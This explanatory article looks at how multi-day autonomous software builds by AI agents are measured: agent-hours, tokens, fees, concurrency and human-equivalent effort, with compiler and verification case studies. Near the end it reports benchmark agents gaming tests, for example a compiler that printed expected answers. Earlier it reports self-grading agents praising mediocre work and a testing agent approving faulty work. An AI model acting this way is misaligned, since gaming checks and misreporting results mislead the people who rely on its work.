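# Measuring multi-day autonomous software builds: agent hours, tokens and human-equivalent effort

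## What gets counted when agents build software for days

An autonomous build is a software project that AI agents carry out over many hours or days with little or no human input while they work. People who run such builds usually announce them with a number, such as the hours the agents ran, the tokens they processed, the bill, the lines of code, or the years a human team would supposedly have needed. These numbers are easy to confuse because several are in hours or dollars, and no fixed rate converts one into another.

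In August 2026, AI agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can execute. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the build in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*. They used EvoX Genesis, their system for running many agents on one project. The agents started on 2 August with two configuration files and no compiler code, and stopped 123.4 hours later, on 7 August. Their combined running time was 666.4 agent-hours, so about 5.4 agents were running at once on average. Genesis archived 1,019 agent episodes, each a separate piece of work by one agent. The model behind the agents, DeepSeek V4 Flash, processed 4.2 billion tokens at a cost of US$44.38. The finished compiler, jcc, contains 219,676 lines of Rust, the language the task required.

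Someone could cite the 4.2 billion to impress readers with the project's scale, or the $44 to impress them with its low cost, but neither figure shows whether the compiler can compile C.

The agents' C compiler, jcc, passed all 220 programs in c-testsuite, a public collection of C tests, and 32 of 36 cases from the test suite of LLVM, the toolkit behind the Clang compiler. The other four cases ran into documented restrictions on non-standard extensions to the language. Huang and colleagues also used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to compare the output of 100 programs compiled with jcc and with Clang. In an early check, 61 agreed, 29 failed to compile, six gave wrong results and four timed out under both compilers. After repairs, 93 agreed and the other seven timed out under both compilers, and a later recheck of the same 100 programs gave the same result. jcc also compiled the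 database program SQLite, which then answered a set of test queries correctly, but the agents did not run SQLite's own much larger test suite.

### How an agent works, and what a token is

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. The model itself only takes in and returns text, so a program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, restarts it, assigns work and runs tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model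 returns a final message.

Text enters and leaves the model as tokens. A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*. Input tokens are the ones the harness sends, and output tokens are the ones the model writes. Because the harness sends the whole conversation at every step, total input grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose a session opens with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000. The hundredth prompt is then 109,000 tokens long, but the hundred prompts total 5.95 million tokens, about 98 percent of which the model has already processed. Providers can reuse the earlier computation when a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and they charge less for this cached input.

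The jcc build shows the same pattern at a large scale. Of its 4.13 billion input tokens, 97.4 percent were cached, so most of the headline token count is text the model reread. Fresh input came to 108 million tokens and output to 64 million, with output making up about 1.5 percent of all tokens. At DeepSeek's listed prices per million tokens ($0.0028 for cached input, $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output), the three parts cost $11.27, $15.16 and $17.95, which add up to the recorded bill. Cached input was a quarter of the cost, and output was two fifths.

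A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. A build that lasts for days overflows it many times. When this happens, the harness can use compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version so the same agent can continue, or a reset, which starts a new agent with a written handoff. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the trade-off in a post on harnesses for long-running work. Compaction preserves continuity, but some models start to wrap up early as the context fills, and compaction does not reliably fix this. A reset does, provided that the handoff contains everything the next agent needs.

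Genesis combines the two. It compresses a conversation at 150,000 tokens, and it divides the project into short sessions, discarding each session's conversation when the session ends. Every new agent starts from the current accepted version of the code and from notes that earlier agents left in the project's folders. Agents launch subagents to work on narrower parts of the project. In the jcc build, this delegation went five levels deep, and up to 29 agents ran at once. Each agent worked in a separate copy of the code, and the agent that had assigned the task reviewed the change before merging it. The median session lasted under 13 minutes. Only the two root sessions, which planned and assigned the work, were much longer. The first spanned most of a day and the second more than four days.

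In the loop that Bolin describes, the work ends with the model's last message, such as a statement that it has added the file, and nothing in the loop checks whether that message is true. The Anthropic engineer found that models asked to grade their own output tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In one trial, a single agent built a program for making video games that looked complete, but the game did not respond to any input. A larger harness used one agent to plan, one to write code and one to test the running program against criteria fixed in advance. It produced a game that the engineer could play, at more than twenty times the cost. The testing agent needed several rounds of tuning because at first it noticed real faults and then approved the work anyway.

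Automated tests are a firmer stopping rule, as long as the tests are right. Huang and colleagues describe a second compiler, which Genesis built with a different model, GLM 5.2. The first full run of its LLVM tests recorded 275 runtime failures. An audit found that 190 of those programs had worked, but the test runner had rejected their output because it mishandled a trailing line break in the reference answers. Two new sets of agents then continued from this compiler, with instructions to reach a 100 percent pass rate. One set, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, removed 50 of the 1,870 cases for documented reasons, such as being meant for another type of processor, and passed all 1,820 that remained. The other, running on GLM 5.2, applied its own filters and passed 1,445 of 1,448, so the two pass rates cover different sets of tests.

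### Resources, output and human-equivalent effort

Published figures about a build fall into three kinds, and most of the confusion comes from mistaking one kind for another.

Resources are what the build used up. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, list five: tokens, computing, tools, elapsed time and human attention, meaning the hours people spend clarifying the task, reviewing, handling exceptions and taking responsibility for the result. They write "Token ≠ Human Hours" and treat tokens as a resource for digital execution. Huang and colleagues record hours, tokens and fees for jcc. They say that operators wrote the specification, chose the test suites, set the limits and started the second phase, but they do not record how long the operators spent on this work.

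Output is the code that exists at the end and the tests it passes. Lines of code are the easiest output to count, but also the easiest to inflate. The jcc total includes comments and blank lines. About 69 hours into the build, an agent mistakenly committed a 74,107-line file of compiler-generated text, which its parent agent removed three seconds later. A line count taken in those three seconds would have overstated the agents' work.

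Wang and Liu prefer to count accepted changes, meaning changes that someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has admitted to the official version. In Genesis, Huang and colleagues could reconstruct the place of 1,015 episodes in the delegation tree, and 929 of these contributed code that survives in the final history. This resembles a count of accepted changes, but the agents themselves did the accepting, so it measures how much of the work the project kept, not whether a person would have approved it.

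Human-equivalent effort is the working time skilled people would need to produce the same result without AI. It is an estimate unless somebody has timed people on the same task. Huang and colleagues give no estimate of it for jcc.

The figures for the two compilers that Genesis built from an empty project differ widely, even though the harness and its limits stayed the same.

| Quantity | Kind | DeepSeek V4 Flash build | GLM 5.2 build |
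|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (hours) | Resource | 123.4 | 136.6 |
| Agent-hours | Resource | 666.4 | 390.6 |
| Tokens (billions) | Resource | 4.20 | 2.27 |
| Model fees (US$) | Resource | 44.38 | 762.59 |
| Lines of Rust | Output | 219,676 | 94,253 |
| c-testsuite programs passed | Output | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 |

The GLM build cost about 17 times as much in fees as the DeepSeek build and used roughly half the tokens. The DeepSeek build ended with more than twice as much Rust, and the two compilers tied on c-testsuite, the only complete outside suite that both ran. The GLM agent-hours are somewhat too low because the archive covers only 504 of the 562 agents. With one run per model, the table cannot show which model builds compilers better, but it does show that which build looks bigger depends on the measure used.

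A long total runtime can come from many short jobs, although readers take runtime as a measure of difficulty more often than any other figure. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) covers 1,755 trials in which agents tried to make existing software faster. Together they used about 369 agent-hours and 8.13 billion tokens, nearly twice the tokens of the jcc build, yet the average session lasted between 8 and 18 minutes depending on the set-up. Spending did not track quality either, and the most expensive combination of harness and model scored worst. Low totals can also mislead, because an agent that fails early does less work and so takes less time and uses fewer tokens. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, therefore reports time and tokens only alongside the share of tasks completed.

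Agent-hours also include time not spent programming. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) gives timings for 36 builds in which agents developed systems that answer questions by searching documents. Testing and analysis, including waits for test jobs, took 57 to 87 percent of the build time on average across the nine tasks. With three of the four model set-ups, writing code took less than 10 percent. Dividing jcc's 666 agent-hours by a 40-hour week gives about four months of a developer's work, but that calculation treats time an agent spends waiting for a test as time a person spent programming.

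Money and lines of code also invite comparisons with human effort. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write another C compiler. Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch*, a digest of an Ars Technica article, lists the resources used as two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, and the output as 100,000 lines of code that can compile a bootable Linux kernel. When modeless posted *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter wrote that he had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build the Linux kernel, and that the model had done it in 2,000 sessions for $20,000.

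The comparison sets one person's years on one task against the resources agents used on another. He spent the decade making an established compiler handle the kernel. The new compiler only had to build a kernel that boots, and the commenter himself quoted the project's admission that the code it produces with every optimisation switched on runs less efficiently than code from the standard GCC compiler with none. To convert the $20,000 into human-equivalent effort, someone would have to estimate how long people would take to write a compiler of that quality, which neither the fee nor the decade shows.

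The opposite mistake is to read human time as machine time. The research organisation METR publishes a 50% time horizon for AI models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon is given in minutes or hours, so it is easy to mistake for a runtime. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as four minutes of skilled human work, but GPT-4 itself may have needed more or less time than that.

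## Hours on the clock and hours summed over agents

The runtime of a build can mean three things. Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of the build to its end, including waiting. Active time excludes periods when no agent was running and counts overlapping time once. Agent-hours are the running times of all the agents added together, so two agents working side by side for an hour add one hour of active time and two agent-hours.

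Biçici, Kaygusuz and colleagues (2026) report all three measures for a single build in *Cross-Platform Application Migration to HarmonyOS*. Their system, HMOS Migrator, uses agents to rewrite Android and iPhone apps for HarmonyOS, the operating system of their employer, the Chinese company Huawei. It began converting NetNewsWire, an iPhone news reader with 117,800 lines of source code, on 17 August 2026 and finished 17.9 hours later. No agent was running for 4.1 of those hours, which leaves 13.8 hours of active time. The agents' separate running times add up to 16.9 hours.

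The run used 86 subagents, but its 16.9 agent-hours were less than the elapsed time. Average concurrency, which is agent-hours divided by elapsed time, was 0.94, or 1.2 if only active time is counted. Most of the subagents must therefore have worked one after another.

Biçici and colleagues also convert elapsed time into a rate, about 15.2 hours per 100,000 lines, and conclude that an app of this size can move to HarmonyOS "within a working day". At that rate the move would take about 18 hours, which is longer than a normal working day. The rate comes from one app, and it measures how fast the system produces code, not how fast it produces a working app. On their check of whether each feature works on the device, the converted NetNewsWire scored 54 percent.

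### What fills the elapsed time

Clock time can include time when a model is generating text, a tool such as a compiler or a test suite is running, or a job is waiting in a queue for a machine. It can also include idle time, when an agent has stopped and nobody has restarted it.

The time spent generating text depends on how much the model writes and how fast the provider's computers produce it. Suppose a build needs 2 million output tokens and 3 hours of tests, with no steps running at the same time. At 50 tokens a second, the text takes 11.1 hours and the whole build takes 14.1 hours. At 200 tokens a second, the text takes 2.8 hours and the build takes 5.8 hours. The 14.1-hour build would sound more impressive in an announcement, even though the tokens, tests and finished program are identical in both cases.

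Generating text four times as fast made this build only 2.4 times as fast, because the tests still took 3 hours. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general formula. If one part of a job takes a share w₁ of the original time and becomes s₁ times faster, and another part takes a share w₂ and becomes s₂ times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂)

times faster. In the example, text took 78.7 percent of the original time and tests took 21.3 percent, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.787/4 + 0.213/1), or 2.4. Even instant text would leave the 3 hours of tests, a speed-up of 4.7.

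Measurements of how agents spend their time vary widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71 to 98 percent of run time to the model, depending on the benchmark and the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which timed 144 tasks, attributes only 40 to 45 percent to the model, 13 to 24 percent to tools, and 31 to 48 percent to starting up the agent and its isolated environment. *AutoRAGBench* found that testing and analysis took more than half the time. Much of the variation comes from when each study starts timing and what the tools do. Reading a file takes a fraction of a second, while a full test suite can take an hour, so a multi-day build of a compiler or an operating system probably spends a larger share of its time on tools than a short benchmark task does.

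A few slow calls take up most of the tool time. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent logs, reports that tool calls averaged 16.8 seconds. Among Claude's calls, 70 percent finished in under a second and together took less than 1 percent of the tool time, while the 4.9 percent that lasted more than a minute took 92 percent. In these logs, one tool launches another agent and a second asks the user a question. Either can take minutes, so logged tool time can include time spent waiting for a person.

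The hours also depend on the computer that runs the tools. *OpenHarmony Bench* includes local builds in its timings, and because builds slow down when the build server is busy or the test device is in a bad state, it compares times only within one environment. Hour counts from builds on different machines are hard to compare for the same reason, and announcements seldom mention the machine.

An agent may be active for only a small part of a project's elapsed time if it has to wait for queues and long jobs. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe an agent that spent ten weeks designing a neural network for recognising images. The agent proposed one change at a time, edited the code, submitted a training job to a shared computing cluster, and ended its turn. A script started its next turn when the job finished. The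 agent tested about a hundred ideas and submitted about 150 jobs, the longest running for six days. Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that the agent was active for roughly 10 percent of the ten weeks, and that queueing and training took the rest.

Ten weeks are 1,680 hours, so 10 percent would be about 168 hours of agent activity. That may be too high, because a typical cycle reportedly involved less than a minute of editing and a few seconds of reading results. At five minutes per cycle, 150 cycles would take 12.5 hours.

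The other 90 percent was probably more training than queueing. The jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), and no job used more than two processors. If the agent ran one job at a time, training must have taken at least 1,200 hours, or about 70 percent of the ten weeks. Safdar and Saadeldin ran the experiments one at a time so that they could trace each result to a single change. Running several at once could have shortened the ten weeks considerably without changing how much the agent did.

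People cause another kind of gap. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. This meant proving mathematically that xv6 meets a precise statement of what it should do, with a program called Rocq checking every step. The two researchers sent the agents thousands of prompts, so the build was not strictly autonomous, but they recorded its hours in unusual detail. The work took 102 days, or 2,448 hours on the clock. At least one agent session was running for 1,272 of those hours (52 percent). Up to eight sessions ran at once, and the running times of all sessions add up to 2,153 hours.

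The researchers counted a session as running unless more than five minutes passed between two messages. The resulting total of 2,153 hours includes time the agents spent waiting for Rocq, which the researchers call substantial. Checking the whole proof took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Taken literally, the five-minute rule would include many short waits but exclude a longer one with no messages, so the total doesn't show how long the agents spent writing proofs. About 9 percent of the sessions are also missing because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. If those sessions were of average length, the full total would be about 2,370 hours.

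After the proof was finished, an agent translated it into Lean, another proof checker. The Lean version checked about five times as fast, partly because the agent had also simplified the proofs. Agents using the faster version from the start would have proved the same theorem with less time spent waiting.

### Several agents at once

To measure how much time jcc's extra agents saved, someone would have to give the same task to a single agent and divide its elapsed time by the team's. The average concurrency of 5.4 and the peak of 29 only measure how many agents ran at once.

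There is a limit to what a team can save, because some steps must wait for others. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with several processors, expresses this limit. If a share p of the work can be split evenly among N workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times faster. This is the formula from the generation-speed example, with the sequential part's speed left unchanged. If 95 percent of a job can be split, no number of workers can make it more than 20 times faster. If half of it can be split, the limit is 2.

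Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five coding agents. Each team had to complete twenty small programming subtasks, such as functions for a mathematics library. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent of one another. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each step needed the one before it, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 3.6 times in the most parallel version, 1.7 in the mixed version and 1.2 in the most serial version.

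The longest chain of dependent steps limits the speed-up. If all the subtasks take equally long, one agent needs twenty steps for the mixed version, and no team can finish in fewer than ten because the longest chain has ten steps. The speed-up is therefore at most 2, even with a hundred agents.

The teams' speed-ups followed the order the law predicts, and the most serial tasks gained almost nothing from extra agents. Teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed below the limit even on the most parallel tasks, while teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it. Mieczkowski and colleagues had assigned the subtasks in advance in these trials, so the agents avoided most of the coordination. When the agents chose their own subtasks, they made conflicting edits and incurred overhead from exchanging messages. The subtasks were small and the teams had at most five members,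 so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the limit than for how 29 agents would perform on a compiler.

The xv6 project also had long chains of dependent steps. The researchers and an agent would try to prove that typing a command at the keyboard produces the right output, find that an earlier specification was too weak, strengthen it and try again. Each round took about an hour, and most rounds exposed only one problem. Seven more agents on the same proof would have run into the same problem at the same time.

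However, the way people or agents plan a project can shorten such a chain and increase the share of work that can be split. Kaashoek and Zeldovich began asking several agents to review a plan before any agent carried it out, which exposed many problems in one round. They also put each function's specification and its proof in separate files, so once agents had agreed on the specifications, they could write the proofs in parallel without interfering with one another.

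Coordination also takes time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this by replacing N in Amdahl's law with N × E, where E is an efficiency factor. When E is 0.8, coordination takes up a fifth of the agents' capacity. The paper's example is a code review in which 80 percent of the work can be split. The table below applies those numbers to an invented job that takes one agent 10 hours.

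| Agents | Speed-up | Elapsed hours | Agent-hours, counting each agent only while it works | Agent-hours, counting every agent from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 7.0 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 4.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 | 3.08 | 3.3 | 12 | 26 |
| 16 | 3.81 | 2.6 | 12 | 42 |

Sixteen agents finish the job 3.8 times as fast as one. They work for a total of 12 hours, including 2 lost to coordination, but counting each agent's time from the start of the job to the end gives 42 hours. Either total could appear in an announcement as "agent-hours". *Model-Native Computing Architecture* offers the formula only as a rule of thumb and warns against inferring the share of parallel work from one observed speed-up, since many combinations of the formula's three quantities would give the same speed-up.

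### Counting the same work twice

Something like the last column of that table happens in real builds. Huang and colleagues calculate jcc's 666.4 agent-hours by adding up the start-to-finish time of every archived episode. The two root sessions together spanned the whole build, so they account for about 123 of those hours. Excluding them and four records whose parent is missing from the archive leaves 541.3 agent-hours, which lowers average concurrency (agent-hours divided by elapsed time) from 5.4 to 4.4. Some of the remaining hours probably also come from agents lower in the tree waiting for their own subagents to report.

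Token counts raise a similar problem. In the Genesis archive, a parent agent's record includes the tokens of the agents it launched and of any agents they launched in turn. Adding up the records of all 1,019 episodes would therefore count most tokens more than once. In the deepest branch, five levels below the root, the last agent's tokens would be counted six times. Huang and colleagues avoid this by taking the total from the two root records, which do not overlap.

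Other logs can undercount agent hours instead. The xv6 total sums the running times of 492 sessions, which launched another 2,765 subagent runs. The description does not make clear whether a subagent's time is counted separately. If it isn't, five subagents working for an hour inside one session would count as one hour, while Genesis would record at least five. The 2,153 hours for xv6 and the 666 for jcc may therefore be counted by different rules, and a ratio between them would mean little.

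Agent-hours also include work that agents repeat or throw away. Agents on the same project can overwrite each other's files or produce the same thing twice. Huang and colleagues found that 78 of 1,015 jcc episodes changed nothing and that five produced changes that never entered the project. Some of the 78 may still have been useful, for instance by checking another agent's work. The xv6 agents lost much more time. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas and definitions without getting closer to its goal, sometimes for days, until the researchers stopped it, discarded the work and wrote a more precise instruction. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each.

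### Whether one agent-hour can replace another

Adding up agent-hours treats them as interchangeable, as if 100 agents for an hour could do what one agent does in 100 hours. Managers once made the same assumption about the person-month, the work of one person for one month. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued against it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He thought the person-month was a fair unit of cost but a misleading unit of progress. Twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve only if the work splits into parts that need no discussion. Otherwise, colleagues have to stop working to teach newcomers the project, and everyone spends time coordinating. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and ten people form 45. His best-known conclusion, which Mieczkowski and colleagues place at the head of their paper,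 is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Part of this argument is weaker for agents. A new agent can read a project's notes in minutes, and no colleague has to stop work to train it. But every new agent has to read those notes, which happened more than a thousand times in Genesis because its sessions were short. Agents also do not all have to talk to each other. Each Genesis agent receives its task from one parent and reports back to it, so 29 agents need 28 such links instead of the 406 that would connect every pair.

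A tree of this kind shifts work onto the agents that manage others. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares one agent with a manager and four "engineer" agents on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents write the missing code of existing Python libraries. On chardet, a library that detects how a text file is encoded, the team raised the share of tests passed from 3.5 to 31.7 percent, but it took 4.6 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. The team also took 327 steps, compared with 64 for the single agent, so longer work may explain the gain as well as teamwork does. On cachetools, where one agent already passed every test, the team took 15 percent longer to do the same. On a third library, simpy, a manager with eight engineers divided the work less carefully, and the extra activity did not produce steady overall progress.

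Adding agents to a late task sometimes helps. While the xv6 researchers were moving their proof to a more realistic model of computer memory, one agent spent about two days repeatedly finding flaws in its own design and revising it. Telling it to step back did not help. The researchers then had a second agent study the failed designs and a third review the new plan. The plan went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, after which the original agent finished that part of the proof in about two hours. There is no evidence that the first agent would have managed this alone with another two days. But the new agents had two days of documented failures to learn from, so a few hours with three agents might not have been enough from the start.

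In other places progress depended on human understanding, which more agents could not speed up. Kaashoek and Zeldovich write that agents went in circles because the two of them had not yet understood the problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) generalizes this in a model where agents take over the routine part of a job and human thinking about the new part remains the sequential share in Amdahl's law. The paper's simulations assume this model rather than test it, but the xv6 project fits the pattern. The paper also describes a way around the limit: people can use extra workers to do more work in the same time, as in Gustafson's law. This often happens when a build has spare agents. Agent-hours then rise because the project has grown, even if its hardest part has not become harder. The distinction between one long task and many separate short ones also matters for METR's time horizon.

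One build can also take fewer elapsed hours but more agent-hours than another. Of the two sets of agents that continued GLM 5.2's compiler, the DeepSeek set stopped after 17.1 elapsed hours and 97.6 agent-hours, and the GLM set after 22.0 elapsed hours and 64.7 agent-hours. The two ended with different test sets, so neither measure shows which set was more efficient.

Even the amount of text that agents write in an hour differs greatly from one build to another.

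| Build | Elapsed hours | Active hours | Agent-hours | Agent-hours per elapsed hour | Output tokens per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetNewsWire migration | 17.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 0.94 | 310,000 |
| xv6 verification | 2,448 | 1,272 | 2,153 | 0.88 | 109,000 |
| jcc compiler | 123.4 | not given | 666.4 | 5.4 | 96,000 |

An agent-hour of the NetNewsWire migration contains about three times as much generated text as an agent-hour of the jcc build. Faster models, shorter waits for tests, or fewer managers left open while others work could produce such a gap. The xv6 figure may be too high, because its token count could include subagents whose hours are missing from the total. A high figure doesn't show that the work was useful, since an agent making no progress can generate text as fast as one that is about to finish.

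## Tokens and money spent

A token count avoids the main weakness of an hour count because it does not depend on how fast the provider generates text or how long agents wait for tests and queues. Providers log every token because they charge for it, so the person who ran a build can look up the total instead of reconstructing it from session records. But the total is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

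### Why most tokens are repeated reading

Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, a short formula gives the total input. If the first prompt is P tokens long and each step adds d tokens, the prompt at step k is P + (k − 1)d tokens long, and n steps together send

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of n, so in a long session twice as many steps use nearly four times as many tokens.

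The cost depends on three prices:

cost = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of a session that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. The model writes 200 of the added tokens and tools return the other 800. Fresh input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25. These are the list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks. The table assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input and that all repeated text gets this discount.

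| Steps | Total input (tokens) | Fresh input | Output | Cost | Cost with no cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.95 million | 109,000 | 20,000 | $3.97 | $30.25 |
| 200 | 21.9 million | 209,000 | 40,000 | $12.89 | $110.50 |
| 400 | 83.8 million | 409,000 | 80,000 | $45.74 | $421.00 |

When a session has four times as many steps, the model writes four times as many tokens but reads 14 times as many, and the session costs 11.5 times as much. In the 400-step session, rereading accounts for 91 percent of the cost, even at the discounted price.

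How a harness divides the work also changes the total. Four sessions of 100 steps, each starting from a 10,000-token handoff, would use 23.8 million tokens and cost $15.86. This is about a third of the cost of the 400-step session, for the same number of steps and amount of new text. The saving shrinks if each new agent has to read many files before starting.

Real logs are as lopsided as the example. Over the whole of SWE-Marathon, agents read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote 192.7 million, so output was about 0.5 percent of the total, compared with 1.5 percent in the jcc build. At the software company JetBrains, the median request to a coding agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*

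Cutting tokens doesn't always lower the cost. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens that tools returned raised the cost by 6.8 percent. The agents took extra steps to identify and reread what was missing, and each step resends the history.

### A 450-fold gap between two C compilers

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* is Carlini's own account of a compiler that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at Anthropic. In two weeks, the agents read 2 billion input tokens, wrote 140 million output tokens and cost just under $20,000. Each agent ran in an endless loop inside an isolated environment, claimed work by writing a small text file, then merged its changes into a shared code repository. No agent directed the others. Like jcc, the compiler is written in Rust.

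Genesis built jcc for $44.38, about 1/450 of the cost of Anthropic's compiler. However, jcc used more tokens according to the published counts, 4.2 billion compared with 2.14 billion. On those counts, Anthropic's build cost about $9.35 per million tokens and jcc about one cent.

Prices and cache discounts can produce a gap of that size for the same work. Huang and colleagues report fresh input, cached input and output separately, so anyone can recalculate the cost of jcc's tokens at other rates.

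| Prices applied to jcc's tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its cache discount (the actual bill) | $44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all input at the fresh price | $597 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, cached input at a tenth of the fresh price | about $4,160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all input at the fresh price | about $22,300 |

The same tokens could have cost 500 times as much, which is more than the gap between the two compilers. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of the fresh input price for cached input, an unusually deep discount that cut jcc's bill by about 93 percent. A study cited in *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed cost model for software built by agents, found that caching cut the cost of agent work by 41 to 80 percent across three other providers.

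The table doesn't show what Genesis would have cost with Opus, since another model would have used a different number of tokens, as GLM 5.2 did in the same harness.

Anthropic's reported cost is hard to reconcile with its token counts. At Opus 4.7's list prices, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens would cost at most $13,500, even with no cache discount, which is $6,500 less than the reported cost. Carlini used Opus 4.6, and its requests may have cost more. The count of 2 billion may also leave out some cached input. Output makes up 6.5 percent of the published total, several times its share in jcc or SWE-Marathon, as would be expected if cached input were missing. At 50 cents per million, $6,500 would pay for 13 billion cached tokens, and Anthropic's build would then have used more than three times as many tokens as jcc instead of half as many. Carlini gives no breakdown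 that would explain the difference.

The two compilers also do different things. Anthropic's can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It compiles large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including the GCC compiler's "torture" suite. It still relies on GCC for a small piece of start-up code on x86. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were too unreliable to use in the demonstration. The specification for jcc required only x86 and its 64-bit version. Huang and colleagues tested it on short programs and on two real projects, SQLite and the compression library LZ4, both far smaller than the Linux kernel.

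Getting a compiler to build the kernel can be expensive. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. When they began to compile the kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. He doesn't say in his post how much of the $20,000 was spent on the kernel. If it was a large share, much of the price gap comes from work that jcc's tests did not require.

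Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates Carlini's announcement to 5 February, six months before the jcc build. Carlini chose the task to test the limits of the newest model. He reports that the previous version, Opus 4.5, could build a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but Carlini rates it well below what an expert Rust programmer would write.

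The $44 shows that by August 2026 model fees were no obstacle to building a C compiler that passes all of c-testsuite. It does not follow that Genesis did a 450th of the work, or that another $44 would buy a compiler that can build Linux. Running both compilers on the same test suites and the same kernel would show how much their capabilities differ, and would cost little compared with the second build.

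### Whether more tokens mean more work

The compiler comparison has only one build on each side. Desai and colleagues ran 1,300 attempts, which give better evidence on whether spending more tokens gets more done. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, such as rewriting a Java program in Rust, cloning the chat program Slack, or making a scientific calculation run faster. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2 to 10 hours per attempt, and hidden tests determined whether an attempt succeeded.

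Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million. A few very long attempts raised the mean, and the longest used 877.4 million. Each of the thirteen combinations succeeded in less than 30 percent of its attempts.

Harder tasks use more tokens and fail more often, so Desai and colleagues ranked attempts by token use within each task. The fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for the fifth that used the most. If all 1,300 attempts were in the ranking, that difference is about eight successes and could be chance. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large token count indicates a large achievement.

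The same model used up to twelve times as many tokens in one harness as in another. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. An estimate of how many tokens a model needs for a task is therefore incomplete unless the harness is specified.

Agents wasted many of these tokens. In Terminus 2, 32 percent of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same attempt, compared with 4 percent in Claude Code. One agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Each repeated call sent the accumulated history to the model again, so a stuck agent can use tokens faster than one that has just started.

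A low token count doesn't guarantee efficiency either. In about one attempt in ten, the agent submitted something designed to get past the tests without doing the work, such as a C compiler that printed the expected answers for known test programs. These attempts used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as legitimate ones on the same task. The benchmark's safeguards caught all 132 that the researchers identified, but someone comparing only token totals would have ranked them among the most efficient.

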